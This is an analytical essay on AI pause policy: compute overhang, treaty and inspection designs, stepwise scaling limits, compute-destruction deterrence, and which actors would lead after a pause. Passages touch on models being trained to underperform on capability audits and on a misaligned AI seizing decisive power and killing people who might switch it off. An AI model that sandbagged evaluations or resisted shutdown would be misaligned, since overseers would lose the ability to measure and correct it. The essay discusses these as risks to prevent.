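As with the dry tinder argument, much depends on how dangerous people think AI is. Belrose has put the risk of extinction or similar disaster from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 per cent. On that estimate, even perfect research could reduce the risk by only one or two percentage points, and a small added danger from faster takeoff would cancel the reduction. Someone who puts the risk at 75 per cent would expect even mediocre research to reduce it by far more.

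### When a smaller benefit is still a benefit

Critics of pausing often move from the claim that a pause would help less than its supporters hope to the claim that it would do harm. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the two. A pause would help less if capabilities partly caught up afterwards, but it would do harm only if they rebounded so fast that, by the time AI reached a given level, researchers had made less progress on alignment than they would have made without the pause.

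By Gan's catch-up figures, a 24-month pause would delay the most powerful AI by only about one year. A supporter who hoped for two years could reasonably be disappointed, but the pause would still provide more time than no pause.

The post's author grants, for the sake of argument, that most alignment progress comes from studying models close to superhuman level. Even then, the objection holds only if developers would use up the overhang in much less time than that progress would otherwise have taken. People who expect most of the useful work to happen near the end usually expect that final period to last a couple of years at most, so developers would have to use up the overhang within months. The author doubts that they could, because a pause reduces demand for chips, research and skilled staff at once, and because many improvements have to come one after another. An overhang in a single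 input would be more worrying if everything else kept advancing at its usual speed.

The author also argues that a rebound is a second-order effect, and that we should presume it is smaller than the direct effect of the delay unless a close look at the details shows otherwise. This is a sensible starting point, and the details examined so far mostly support it for a short pause, but not for one that lets compute grow for many years while governments hold software back. If the takeoff after such a pause lasts weeks instead of a year or two, researchers lose nearly all of their time with the strongest models, and it is no longer reasonable to presume that the delay matters more.

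The argument is also stronger for people who expect superintelligence soon. If it would otherwise arrive within two years, a three-year pause that holds prevents it from arriving in that time. If it is twenty years away, the same pause achieves very little, and even a small rebound could outweigh the benefit.

### Pausing late

A rival proposal is to pause near the end, on the grounds that the most useful research needs strong models. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises it as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of the cases he considers, developers should reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

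Bostrom, a philosopher who studies existential risk, counts only the interests of people who already exist. For them, delay is harmful, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He assumes people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if it goes well. On those figures, launching superintelligence at once would raise average life expectancy even if it had a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone.

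That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes the launch safer, Bostrom often recommends a delay, though usually of less than ten years. As a rough guide, if the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and people face a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year in the meantime, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points or more. The longest delays are warranted when safety research is moderately productive. If it is very productive, a short delay is enough to reduce the risk, and if it is very unproductive, the delay should usually be short too because waiting achieves little.

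None of this shows that a longer pause would increase the chance of losing control. Bostrom would end the pause earlier than someone who cares only about that chance, because he also counts the people who would die during it. He deliberately leaves out future generations, but notes that if they count too, even very long delays can in theory be worth it when they lower the risk of extinction.

According to Gan, Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. Gan also takes from Bostrom the idea that a later pause can be worth more because stronger models make safety research more productive. In Gan's own scenario, this favours a later pause only if knowledge gained earlier also fades, and even then the best time to start is about halfway through takeoff.

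Bostrom's advice to pause late seems to conflict with Gan's finding that a late pause can raise the risk. Much of the difference is in how the model is used during the pause. Gan's state hazard comes from a model in use, and near the end of takeoff it becomes so high that waiting a year is very dangerous. Bostrom wants to pause before full deployment. If developers could keep the model isolated, run it only for research and protect it from theft, its state hazard might be low enough for a late pause to be worthwhile.

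Studying a model safely requires good containment before anyone understands it well. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a model can be dangerous even when its developers are only studying it.

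## Ways to end a pause without a jump

Estimates of a jump assume that chips and methods pile up during a pause and that developers use them as fast as they can once it ends. Governments and companies could change either condition. Several people who take the overhang seriously have proposed ways to do so, and their proposals differ most in what inspectors would need to be able to see.

### Limiting chips and research as well as training

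Governments could avoid a jump by stopping hardware and algorithms from improving during a pause. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the global pause he would want if everyone shared his view of the risks. It would stop work on making general AI more capable, building more hardware for large training runs, and researching algorithms that would add much to capability. He feared that pausing only training runs might lead to much faster progress afterward than if nobody had paused. He still thought an American moratorium on larger runs would probably be good without limits on hardware or algorithms, provided it had broad public support, but he had very low confidence in this view. He thought a pause would be bad if it relied on executive orders that the next government was likely to overturn.

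*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that covers training, chips and research and could last for decades. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that 50 to 100 models had passed by mid-2025. They would also move every cluster of more than 16 H100-class chips to declared sites under inspection. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a training run on them would take about two years to reach the limit.

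Chip factories would keep running, but a council led by the United States and China could limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth. If it allowed only one new chip for each old one, and chips improved by 30 per cent a year, the world's computing capacity would still grow about 2.2 times in three years, compared with 4.5 times if spending stayed flat. If algorithms had not improved during the pause, the jump at its end would amount to less than three months of progress, based on Ho and colleagues' figures. Limiting computing operations instead of the number of chips would prevent even that jump.

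Inspectors could probably enforce the limit on production because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

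Research is even harder to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the smallest cluster that could train a dangerous model would shrink by two-thirds each year, until inspectors had to monitor ordinary computers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, suggests that an international agency could lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. This would stop the permitted models from becoming more capable, but it would also enlarge the overhang. After three years of threefold gains, the limit would be 1/27 of its original size, so developers who returned to the original size when the pause ended would have 27 times as much effective compute as the day before.

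The draft treaty bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Monitoring chips would not be enough, because the treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without inspection, and eight would have sufficed for about half the innovations listed by Peter Barnett, one of the drafters.

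People who see research as the problem disagree about whether to keep it secret. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and have the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. Another replied that if someone then discovered a very efficient method, both governments would know about it, and each could use it without telling the other.

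Even a fully enforced treaty leaves the existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could use them to break out of the treaty quickly. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories, they say, a breakout might take a decade or more. They kept the chips so that people could go on using today's models, and they rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement to prevent a breakout. One precedent they cite for numerical limits is the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which is an awkward example given the American naval build-up that followed.

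### Raising the limit in steps

Governments could instead let inputs accumulate but control how quickly developers use them, so the second premise would not hold. Under Karnofsky's pause, developers would scale up a little once the risk was clearly negligible, then stop again before it rose above that level. He thought the whole process might take decades. OpenAI similarly proposed that companies prove their safeguards before each agreed level of capability.

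The size and timing of the steps determine whether developers ever use up the overhang. In the cautious three-year example, effective compute could rise 17-fold when the pause ends, and the amount available grows about 2.6-fold a year after that. If regulators allow a threefold increase at once and another every four months, developers catch up with the available compute at the fourth step, a year after the first. If a year of testing separates the steps, catching up takes more than a decade, and a large overhang remains for most of that time. In the high case, the available compute grows about 65-fold a year, so even with a threefold step every four months, developers fall further behind each year.

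Assessors learn more about the model from a longer test, but a longer test also leaves the overhang in place for longer. Regulators can avoid this tradeoff only by slowing the inputs too.

Ending a pause in steps also requires the right unit for measuring each step. Training operations are fairly easy to count, but if developers have been holding back better algorithms, a threefold increase in operations could bring a far larger increase in capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends measuring capability directly, with a broad index of many tests, some of them private. Auditors would need access to models that a company uses only internally. A company might train a model to do badly on the tests, but auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the same tasks.

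Stepwise release protects against a hasty decision to resume, which was Belrose's main worry. It does not help if the pause collapses, because a government that has left an agreement in a crisis will not wait four months between training runs.

### Selling existing models in the meantime

*How to pace the US frontier* appeared in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways to slow automated AI development. It sets out four options for American regulators. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies must use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers.

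Under this option, researchers would have no compute for experiments, so they would find fewer new methods and part of the first premise would no longer hold. Companies would also keep earning money, which would give them less reason to break the pause or lobby against it. But they would use that money to buy more chips, which they could switch to training on the day the rule ended.

Auditors would have to confirm that companies use no compute to train or improve models. A company could evade a simple check by having a customer generate training data with its models and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore also forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Companies could still stockpile training data before the pause began, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

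The pause also does little to help researchers understand the models. In Gan's scenario, safety research continues at half its usual speed when all compute is used to serve customers, since researchers can still learn from the models in use. The AI Futures Project treats this option as a stopgap until regulators have something better ready.

### Slowing research without stopping it

Under the second option, each company must use at least, say, 70 per cent of its compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Developers keep using new methods as they find them, so fewer accumulate unused. This weakens the first premise but doesn't remove it, because chips still accumulate. If the rule lapsed and a company went back to spending half its compute on capability research, as in Gan's scenario, the compute for that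 research would immediately increase tenfold, from 5 to 50 per cent of the total. On Gan's assumption about research speed, the research would go about 3.2 times as fast.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and much work is both. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then fund work that all its competitors could use. However, companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to models that use those methods.

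The third option is a lag, which would let companies use a model for AI research only at least nine months after it finished training. Anthropic's 14-day delay is a much milder rule of the same kind. A lag weakens the third premise, because a new model cannot immediately help to build its successor. A developer could still make one very large jump with accumulated chips, but it would have to wait nine months before using the resulting model to make another. To enforce the lag, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.

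In Gan's calculations, the minimum shares work better than the lag. Across ten versions of his scenario, minimum shares for customers and safety research lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. A lag lowers it by up to 36 points in some versions and raises it by up to 12 in others. A lag slows research most when models are improving fastest, so developers spend more of the extra time with models that are already dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, both rules raise the probability of catastrophe, the minimum shares by 5.4 points and the lag by 16.8.

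#### A cap on monthly risk

The fourth option is to limit the risk directly. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates and require each company to keep its risk below a limit, for example 1 per cent a month. This would make the fourth premise false, since a company with a large overhang could use it only as fast as assessors thought safe. It would also give companies a reason to adopt slower but safer methods, because a safer company would be allowed to go faster.

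The limit of 1 per cent per company per month is based on the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could lower the total risk to about 40 per cent. Three companies at the limit would reach that total after about 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A monthly cap on risk only weakly limits the total risk over a long takeoff. Gan's combined limit for three companies is 4.9 per cent a month, which permits a total risk of up to 77 per cent over 30 months. The cap also makes the length of the delay unpredictable. In his scenario, it delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

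Nobody can measure the risk that the government would be capping. Companies will press assessors for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project acknowledges both problems. It also acknowledges that assessments of near-term risk can miss some of the harm a company does to everyone else's prospects. The overhang is a likely example, because a company that waits while its chips accumulate may look very safe this month even though it is adding to the danger of a later collapse.

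### Spending new compute on safety instead of speed

Gan proposes that developers keep buying chips during the pause but not use them to catch up. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute at the start of takeoff and would normally spend 50 on capability research. It spends the first year entirely on safety research, and by the end of that year it has 400 units. It can then begin its original schedule with the same 50 units, now an eighth of its compute instead of half.

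An eighth is enough at every later stage too, because the developer's compute keeps growing as fast as the original schedule requires. If K(t) is total compute in month t, G its growth rate, x the usual research share and τ the delay in months, then u months into the schedule

x e^(−Gτ) K(τ + u) = x K(u)

The left side is the delayed developer's research compute, and the right side is what it would have used without the delay. Gan calls this a replay. Every milestone arrives exactly a year late, and takeoff still lasts 18 months after the pause. If the developer used the usual half of its compute for research, takeoff would last 11.2 months. The replay therefore keeps the second premise from being true, and the chips that would have shortened takeoff go to safety research.

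Gan asks whether a developer could keep two promises this way: to hold the monthly hazard below 0.0492 and to reach no milestone more than a year late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that limit, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's central estimate of productivity, for a total of 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the year of delay. If research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the central estimate, no plan can keep both promises.

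Both promises hold under the replay as long as research productivity is at least 0.69 times the central estimate. At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed even when research productivity equals the central estimate.

Under this plan, customers get no service until takeoff ends in month 30, because safety research takes all the compute that the replay does not need. Over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value of the service, since much better models later make up for most of the wait, but over the first two years they lose all of it. A company that depends on sales to pay for its chips could hardly survive this without outside money, but Gan's model assumes that compute keeps growing anyway.

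A regulator with better evidence about safety research could choose a version in which customers lose less value. If the productivity of that research is certain to be at least the central estimate, the developer can study safety for only 7.5 months, then give 21 per cent of its compute to capability research, 40 per cent to safety and 39 per cent to customers. Customers lose about 4 per cent of the value over five years and about half of the value over two years, and the probability of catastrophe is again 8 per cent.

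These results depend on whether early lessons still apply to later models. If half of the knowledge is lost as capability rises, the replay works only if research is more productive than the central estimate. Gan's formula also leaves out methods that developers accumulate but don't yet use. If developers ended the year with methods that made research compute three times as effective, they would have to cut the research share from 12.5 per cent to about 4 per cent to stay on schedule.

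An inspector would have to check the share of compute used for capability research and whether the rest really went to safety. A greater difficulty is that the overhang still exists. At any point in the replay, the developer could return to its usual research share and immediately have four times the research compute. A company that saw a rival catching up would be strongly tempted to do so.

### Destroying the new data centres

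*AI 2040: Plan A* plans for the possibility that its agreement might collapse, and tries to make a collapse less dangerous. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, slow AI development, and pause it in 2035 at the level of top human experts. They restart in 2040, or later if researchers still cannot make more capable AI safe. Inspectors count chips, and companies train models only in audited data centres.

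Compute keeps growing during a pause. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains how the plan would deal with this through mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal failed, both sides would lose the data centres built since it was made. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new machines. Or each could build where its rival could easily seize them, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, China would destroy its own machines in Canada before American forces could take them.

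If this plan works, it removes the part of the overhang that comes from new chips, so half of the first premise no longer holds. The countries would restart the race with roughly the compute they had in 2029, which would make the dry tinder argument much weaker. The plan also gives each country a reason to keep the deal, since breaking it would destroy that country's own new data centres along with its rival's. The plan's designers hope that destroying the data centres would not start a war, because they are in third countries.

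Both countries would keep every method published since 2029, including the banned ones, because nobody can destroy what researchers have learned. If these methods made the remaining chips ten times as effective, a runaway loop of AI research would still go about five times as fast as before the deal, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how speed depends on compute.

Hidden chips would also matter more once the other chips were destroyed. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. If the world's compute grew 100-fold and 1 per cent of it stayed hidden, the hidden chips would provide as much compute as the whole world had at the start. Tracking chips from the factory should make the hidden share much smaller, but whoever held the largest secret stock would gain the most from destroying the rest.

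The threat to destroy the new data centres may not be credible. By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs, and AI does most of the work. A government that destroyed the data centres would wreck its own economy, so a country caught in a small violation might reasonably expect its rival to do nothing. Switches that disable the data centres carry the opposite danger, because a government that found a way to block its rival's switch could disable the rival's machines and keep its own. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centres is a good idea only if they can be reliably destroyed.

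The agreement also has to hold for a long time. In Gan's model, each country must monitor the other more closely as compute grows, because a country that cheated could catch up sooner. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the deal is worth. This happens after 18.9 months in his main example, and after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. Countries in the model respond to cheating by restarting their own development, so it doesn't test whether the threat of destruction would make a deal last longer. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would still be roughly 15 per cent if it did.

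## Who would lead when scaling resumes

The fifth premise of the objection is that a pause leaves power in worse hands, or in too few. Apart from the moral question of whether one dominant power would be worse than several, there is a factual question about which a pause makes more likely. An overhang shortens takeoff, so a head start of a given length puts the leader further ahead, which favours a unipolar outcome. But the pause also gives followers time to catch up, so more actors start level when scaling resumes, which favours a multipolar outcome.

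### Why a head start counts for more

One developer could resume scaling three months before its rivals, perhaps because they take that long to notice a secret restart. Under Gan's catch-up formula, a longer pause leads to a shorter takeoff, so the same three-month lead would cover a much larger share of the takeoff.

The formula also gives the late starter's position when the leader finishes, if both have equal compute and neither learns from the other.

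| Length of pause | Takeoff after release | Three months as a share of takeoff | Late starter's progress when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 17% | 71% |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 27% | 54% |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 46% | 33% |

The last column is a percentage of Gan's capability scale. Without a pause, the late starter is well into the second half of the scale when the leader reaches the top. After a 24-month pause, it is only a third of the way up.

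The head start still lasts only three months, though. To gain decisive power, the leader has to use its better AI before the rival catches up, for example to disable the rival's weapons or data centres. If that takes longer than three months, perhaps because the leader has to build factories first, a shorter takeoff doesn't help it much.

A joint pause can shorten the leading developer's head start in time without narrowing its lead in capability. Suppose two developers with equal compute are three months of progress apart, and both pause and resume on the same days. After a 24-month pause, the follower needs only about three weeks to reach the level at which the leader stopped. But the leader has sped up as well, so by Gan's formula the gap in capability when the leader finishes is exactly what it would have been without the pause. The follower then finishes about two weeks after the leader,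 instead of about four, and this shorter lead time slightly favours a multipolar outcome.

### How followers catch up

In Gan's model of agreements between countries, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts. It takes this long because the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader, and this learning slows as the gap shrinks. The follower can copy published methods, train on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal secrets. Gan assumes that such learning closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so the follower increasingly depends on its own, much slower research. In a simplified version of the model with constant research speeds, the follower closes the first half of the gap in about four months and the second half in another eight.

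If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the follower can close it faster as compute grows. A follower that secretly resumes after 12 months can reach the leader's paused level in 8.6 months, and one that resumes after 24 months can do so in 5.74. The added compute speeds up the follower's own research but not its copying from the leader. A plan for responding to cheating can therefore go out of date while both countries are still complying. If the follower secretly resumed in month 12 and the leader noticed ten months later, the follower would already have passed the leader.

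A more evenly matched follower could catch up even sooner. With the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, and in 1.2 months after both had paused for 24 months.

A follower that passes the leader during a pause can still complete takeoff second. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research goes only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, and once the follower is in front it has nobody to copy. If the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the scheduled end, the follower passes the leader's paused level, but the leader still completes takeoff first, in month 39.6. Catching up may let the follower start level with the leader, but the follower also needs comparable compute to finish at the same time.

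#### What the model assumes

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up are the AI Futures Project's judgements about the United States and China. Gan chose the rate of learning to fit them, so the 81 per cent follows from those judgements, not from measurement. He also assumes that both countries' compute keeps growing at the same rate however long they pause, and that the follower sticks to a fixed research plan.

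The part of Gan's model about agreements also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, and Gan chose illustrative values for how much governments care about survival and control. The model treats a country as having lost its strategic position once a rival passes its paused level, even though the follower in the model would go on to finish second. That is reasonable only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because a government could use it to attack.

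The longer the leader and the follower both pause, the less time the follower needs to catch up, as long as it does some research of its own and its compute keeps growing. This trend is more certain than the dates. If investors stopped paying for chips, the catch-up time would shrink more slowly.

### One company pauses

When a single company stops, its rivals have little reason to wait for it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize. They complete takeoff in 18 months, whereas under the common rule that is best for all three it would take 69 months. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down too, but by less.

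If one company pauses, its rivals would probably take the lead. If it has several strong rivals, the outcome would stay roughly as multipolar as before, with one fewer company at the front. If it had been far ahead, the pause would make the field more level. If it had only one serious rival, the pause could favour a unipolar outcome, since that rival would then be alone in front. Anthropic's planned delay of six weeks or more and OpenAI's 11-day halt are probably too short to have any of these effects, unless takeoff is already very fast.

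One company's pause also adds little to the overhang, because the others keep using new chips and methods as they arrive. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that developers have made the necessary breakthroughs about as early as the available compute allowed, which leaves little or no overhang. He also describes AI progress so far as highly democratic. He probably understates the overhang, since OpenAI could have used all its chips for a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's. But he has a point about competition, because as long as several companies work close to the limit of what is feasible, none has enough unused compute to pull far ahead of the others.

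A rule that bound every company would prevent the change of leadership. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, doesn't do this. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because each company gains just as much as before by speeding up.

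Publishing research findings would have a stronger effect. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. That would strongly favour a multipolar outcome. But real companies publish late and keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the companies publish.

### One country pauses

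The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the American companies paused. On that estimate, a one-year American pause would end with the two countries roughly level, which favours a multipolar outcome, and a longer pause would end with China ahead. Whether China stayed ahead would depend on compute, since the American companies would resume with far more of it.

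A country can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's main example, a leader that devotes just under 1 per cent of its compute to capability research stays ahead of the follower indefinitely. Takeoff then lasts nearly four years, but the lead becomes so small that the leader has almost no time to react if the follower speeds up. The 1 per cent figure depends on the follower having very little research capacity of its own. If China has more capacity than Gan assumes, the United States would have to devote more compute to stay in front.

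If American companies improved their security quickly during a pause, the United States could end up with a larger lead than it would have had by racing. The AI Futures Project says that these companies are far from able to protect their models against foreign governments, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might obtain it almost immediately. A pause would also leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to copy. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to only 13.3. On these figures, protecting secrets preserves a lead better than restricting the follower's chips, although the model leaves out the cost of either.

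### Everyone pauses and resumes together

If everyone stops and restarts on the same day, the result depends on what they share in the meantime.

A pause would favour the leader if developers share nothing and keep their proportions of the world's compute. Two equally equipped developers would end takeoff as far apart in capability as they would have without the pause, but a follower that depends on copying would do worse, because takeoff is shorter and it can still copy only so much each month. In a rough calculation with Gan's equations, a follower that starts six months behind has climbed about 35 per cent of the capability scale when the leader finishes if nobody pauses, about 27 per cent after a 12-month joint pause, and less than 20 per cent after a 24-month one.

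Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the designers of Plan A want to slow research and spread power across more companies and countries. 80,000 Hours describes the aim as letting several companies in several countries reach comparable capability. Under the plan, companies would publish their research, and China and the rest of the world would build data centres faster than the United States. Forethought gives the resulting shares of compute.

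| | Before the agreement | In 2040 under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

China's compute would rise from a tenth of America's to more than half. With the same methods available to everyone, this pause makes a multipolar outcome more likely.

The United States would have to agree to full publication of research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by an employee of METR, favours this but says it would be very hard to achieve, partly because the country would give up much of its lead over China. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares full publication with three alternatives. Governments could let companies withhold some findings, let them keep their methods secret under strong security, or ban all large-scale AI research so that there would be no new methods to publish. Each alternative would probably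 preserve more of the American lead, so a US government that accepts a joint pause may still insist on terms that favour a unipolar outcome.

Some countries may also refuse to join. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose expects a pause to either cover too few countries or not happen at all. If a capable country stays outside, the members, like a single country that pauses, can wait only as long as the outsider needs to catch up.

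### A joint pause breaks down

A unipolar outcome is most likely if the pause breaks down through secret cheating. In Forethought's dry tinder argument, a secret project late in Plan A could reach superintelligence within a week, so a lead of a few days could matter more than a lead of several months does today.

By the time scaling resumes, many more companies and countries would be able to compete for the lead. The world is multipolar during the pause, but the balance is fragile. As countries become more equal in compute and methods, each has less time to respond when another breaks the pause. The measures that spread power during the pause therefore also make it easier for one actor to seize it.

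Inspection may not prevent this even when it is good enough to discourage cheating. In Gan's main example, the minimum monitoring needed to deter a country would catch cheating in time in only about 32 per cent of cases. That is enough to deter it because a country that is caught ends up in a race, which is much worse for it than the agreement. But a government that misjudged its chances, or cared more about winning than Gan assumes, might cheat anyway, and about 68 per cent of such attempts would succeed.

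What a cheater gains also depends on its resources. A leader with most of the world's compute could turn a secret restart into lasting control, while the weak follower in Gan's example would probably lose the lead again. If the agreement collapses openly and everyone restarts at once, several countries may stay close together for a while. Forethought still thinks China could end up dominant, because Plan A would have removed most of the American advantage in chips and methods while China kept its industrial advantage.

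#### What could stop a breakout

Rivals might physically prevent one actor from winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, and they consider such sabotage relatively easy. If they are right, a breakout would fail and several powers would remain. But the rivals would have to discover the project before it finished, which is plausible in five months but much less so in a week.

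Plan A's threat to destroy the new data centres is meant to have a similar effect, but carrying it out could slow takeoff and still leave one country clearly ahead. Chips in storage would survive, and Forethought notes that the countries hold these in roughly their old proportions, so China's compute would fall from about half of America's back to a tenth. A country that cheated might also copy its models and methods elsewhere before losing its machines, and then begin rebuilding with a head start.

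Enforcing a pause by destroying data centres would be harder to organise with three powers. If Europe caught up, the United States might be able to reach some of its data centres and only China the others. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy those, and could not stop China and Europe if they cheated together.

### Who controls the pause

Enforcing a pause can concentrate power even if no developer gets ahead. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose argues that a global pause would need institutions powerful enough to create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. She considers such a tyranny an existential risk, so she would oppose a global pause even if governments could make it work.

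Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan under which the United States and China would decide who may develop AI. The few companies that design and make AI chips are all in these two countries or in countries they strongly influence. The two governments would order the chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. Ten AI companies might then have equally good models while all depending on the same two governments for permission to operate. Counting AI developers would therefore overstate how widely power was shared.

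Defenders of a pause reply that governments already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without creating a global tyranny, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This reply is good for a pause that covers only large training runs, but weaker for one that lasts decades, because governments would eventually have to watch ordinary computers and individual researchers. Officials could also use the permitted AI models to make their surveillance cheaper, which they can't do with nuclear material.

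The design of the rules can limit abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on how companies divide their compute applies to all of them equally, so a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. An official might take a bribe to overlook a violation, but because the rule is clear, others could detect this more easily than a biased estimate of a company's risk. Under Plan A, each country would also help inspect the other, which would make it harder for either to cheat. Mutual inspection doesn't protect companies, citizens or smaller countries from rules that both governments agree on.

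Publishing how companies train their models would help protect against both companies and governments. *Total research transparency would be nice* notes that it would make it much harder for a company to build secret loyalties into AI systems that governments and armies rely on. Without such checks, a few people could also gain control during an unrestricted race, so evaluating Belrose's argument requires comparing that risk with the risk under a pause. Her fear is strongest as an objection to a global pause with no end date, and much weaker against a one-year national rule that expires unless the legislature renews it.

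## How the two moral views judge one dominant power and several rivals

A dominant power could be the global tyranny that Belrose fears, an AI with no interest in people, or a well-meaning government. Several rivals could make peace or destroy one another. People who care most about preventing extinction and people who care most about preventing suffering rank these outcomes differently, sometimes in opposite orders.

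### An AI that is indifferent to people

Suppose one AI gains decisive power and pursues a goal unrelated to human welfare, such as proving as many theorems as possible. It could kill everyone without hating anyone, because people take up land and energy that it could use for its goal, and they might try to switch it off.

On a view focused on extinction, this is the main disaster, and it leaves nobody who could undo the damage. Sotala and Gloor observe that earlier writers mostly treated this as the worst case and assumed the resulting future would have no value.

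For someone who puts suffering first, a future can be far worse than one with no value. The deaths matter, but so does whatever the AI creates afterward. If it covered the planet with machinery that felt nothing, the harm would end with the deaths. Sotala and Gloor give two reasons to fear that the harm would continue.

The AI would probably build many simpler systems to carry out its plans. Animals seem to have evolved pain because it guides behaviour, and an AI might give its workers something similar if that were the most efficient way to control them. It might have no reason to give them pleasure as well. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. Negative emotions would therefore be more useful for keeping workers obedient.

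To study psychology, it might also simulate human minds in enough detail that they were conscious, and delete them afterwards. To predict what other civilisations it might meet, it could simulate the evolution of life many times, including all the hunger and disease. Removing the suffering would take effort and could make the results less accurate, according to the *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent such outcomes.

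Nobody knows how likely any of this is, because nobody knows what a system needs in order to suffer. An indifferent AI could unintentionally create enormous numbers of victims if very simple programs can suffer, but it might create few or none if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model.

It is also unclear whether people would do better. They have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and by 2020 they were killing about 70 billion a year. Few of them wanted animals to suffer, but they wanted cheap meat. Someone with a suffering-focused view can therefore think human extinction would be terrible and still be unsure whether it would lead to more suffering than a future that humans control.

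### An AI or group with broadly good aims

Both views favour a single power most when that power means well. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence that became the only decision-maker at the highest level could prevent almost any outcome it aimed to prevent. It could stop wars and reckless AI projects, which would satisfy people who worry about extinction. It could also stop anyone from using advanced technology for cruelty, so superintelligence could prevent s-risks as well as cause them.

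Whether the cure works depends on exactly what "broadly good" means. An AI might care about humans and sufficiently similar minds, but not about the systems that work for it. Sotala and Gloor imagine a classical utilitarian AI that accepts Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. To save time, such an AI might send out robots that suffer rather than design painless ones. An AI's creators might also tell it to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, and some owners would almost certainly use theirs to be cruel.

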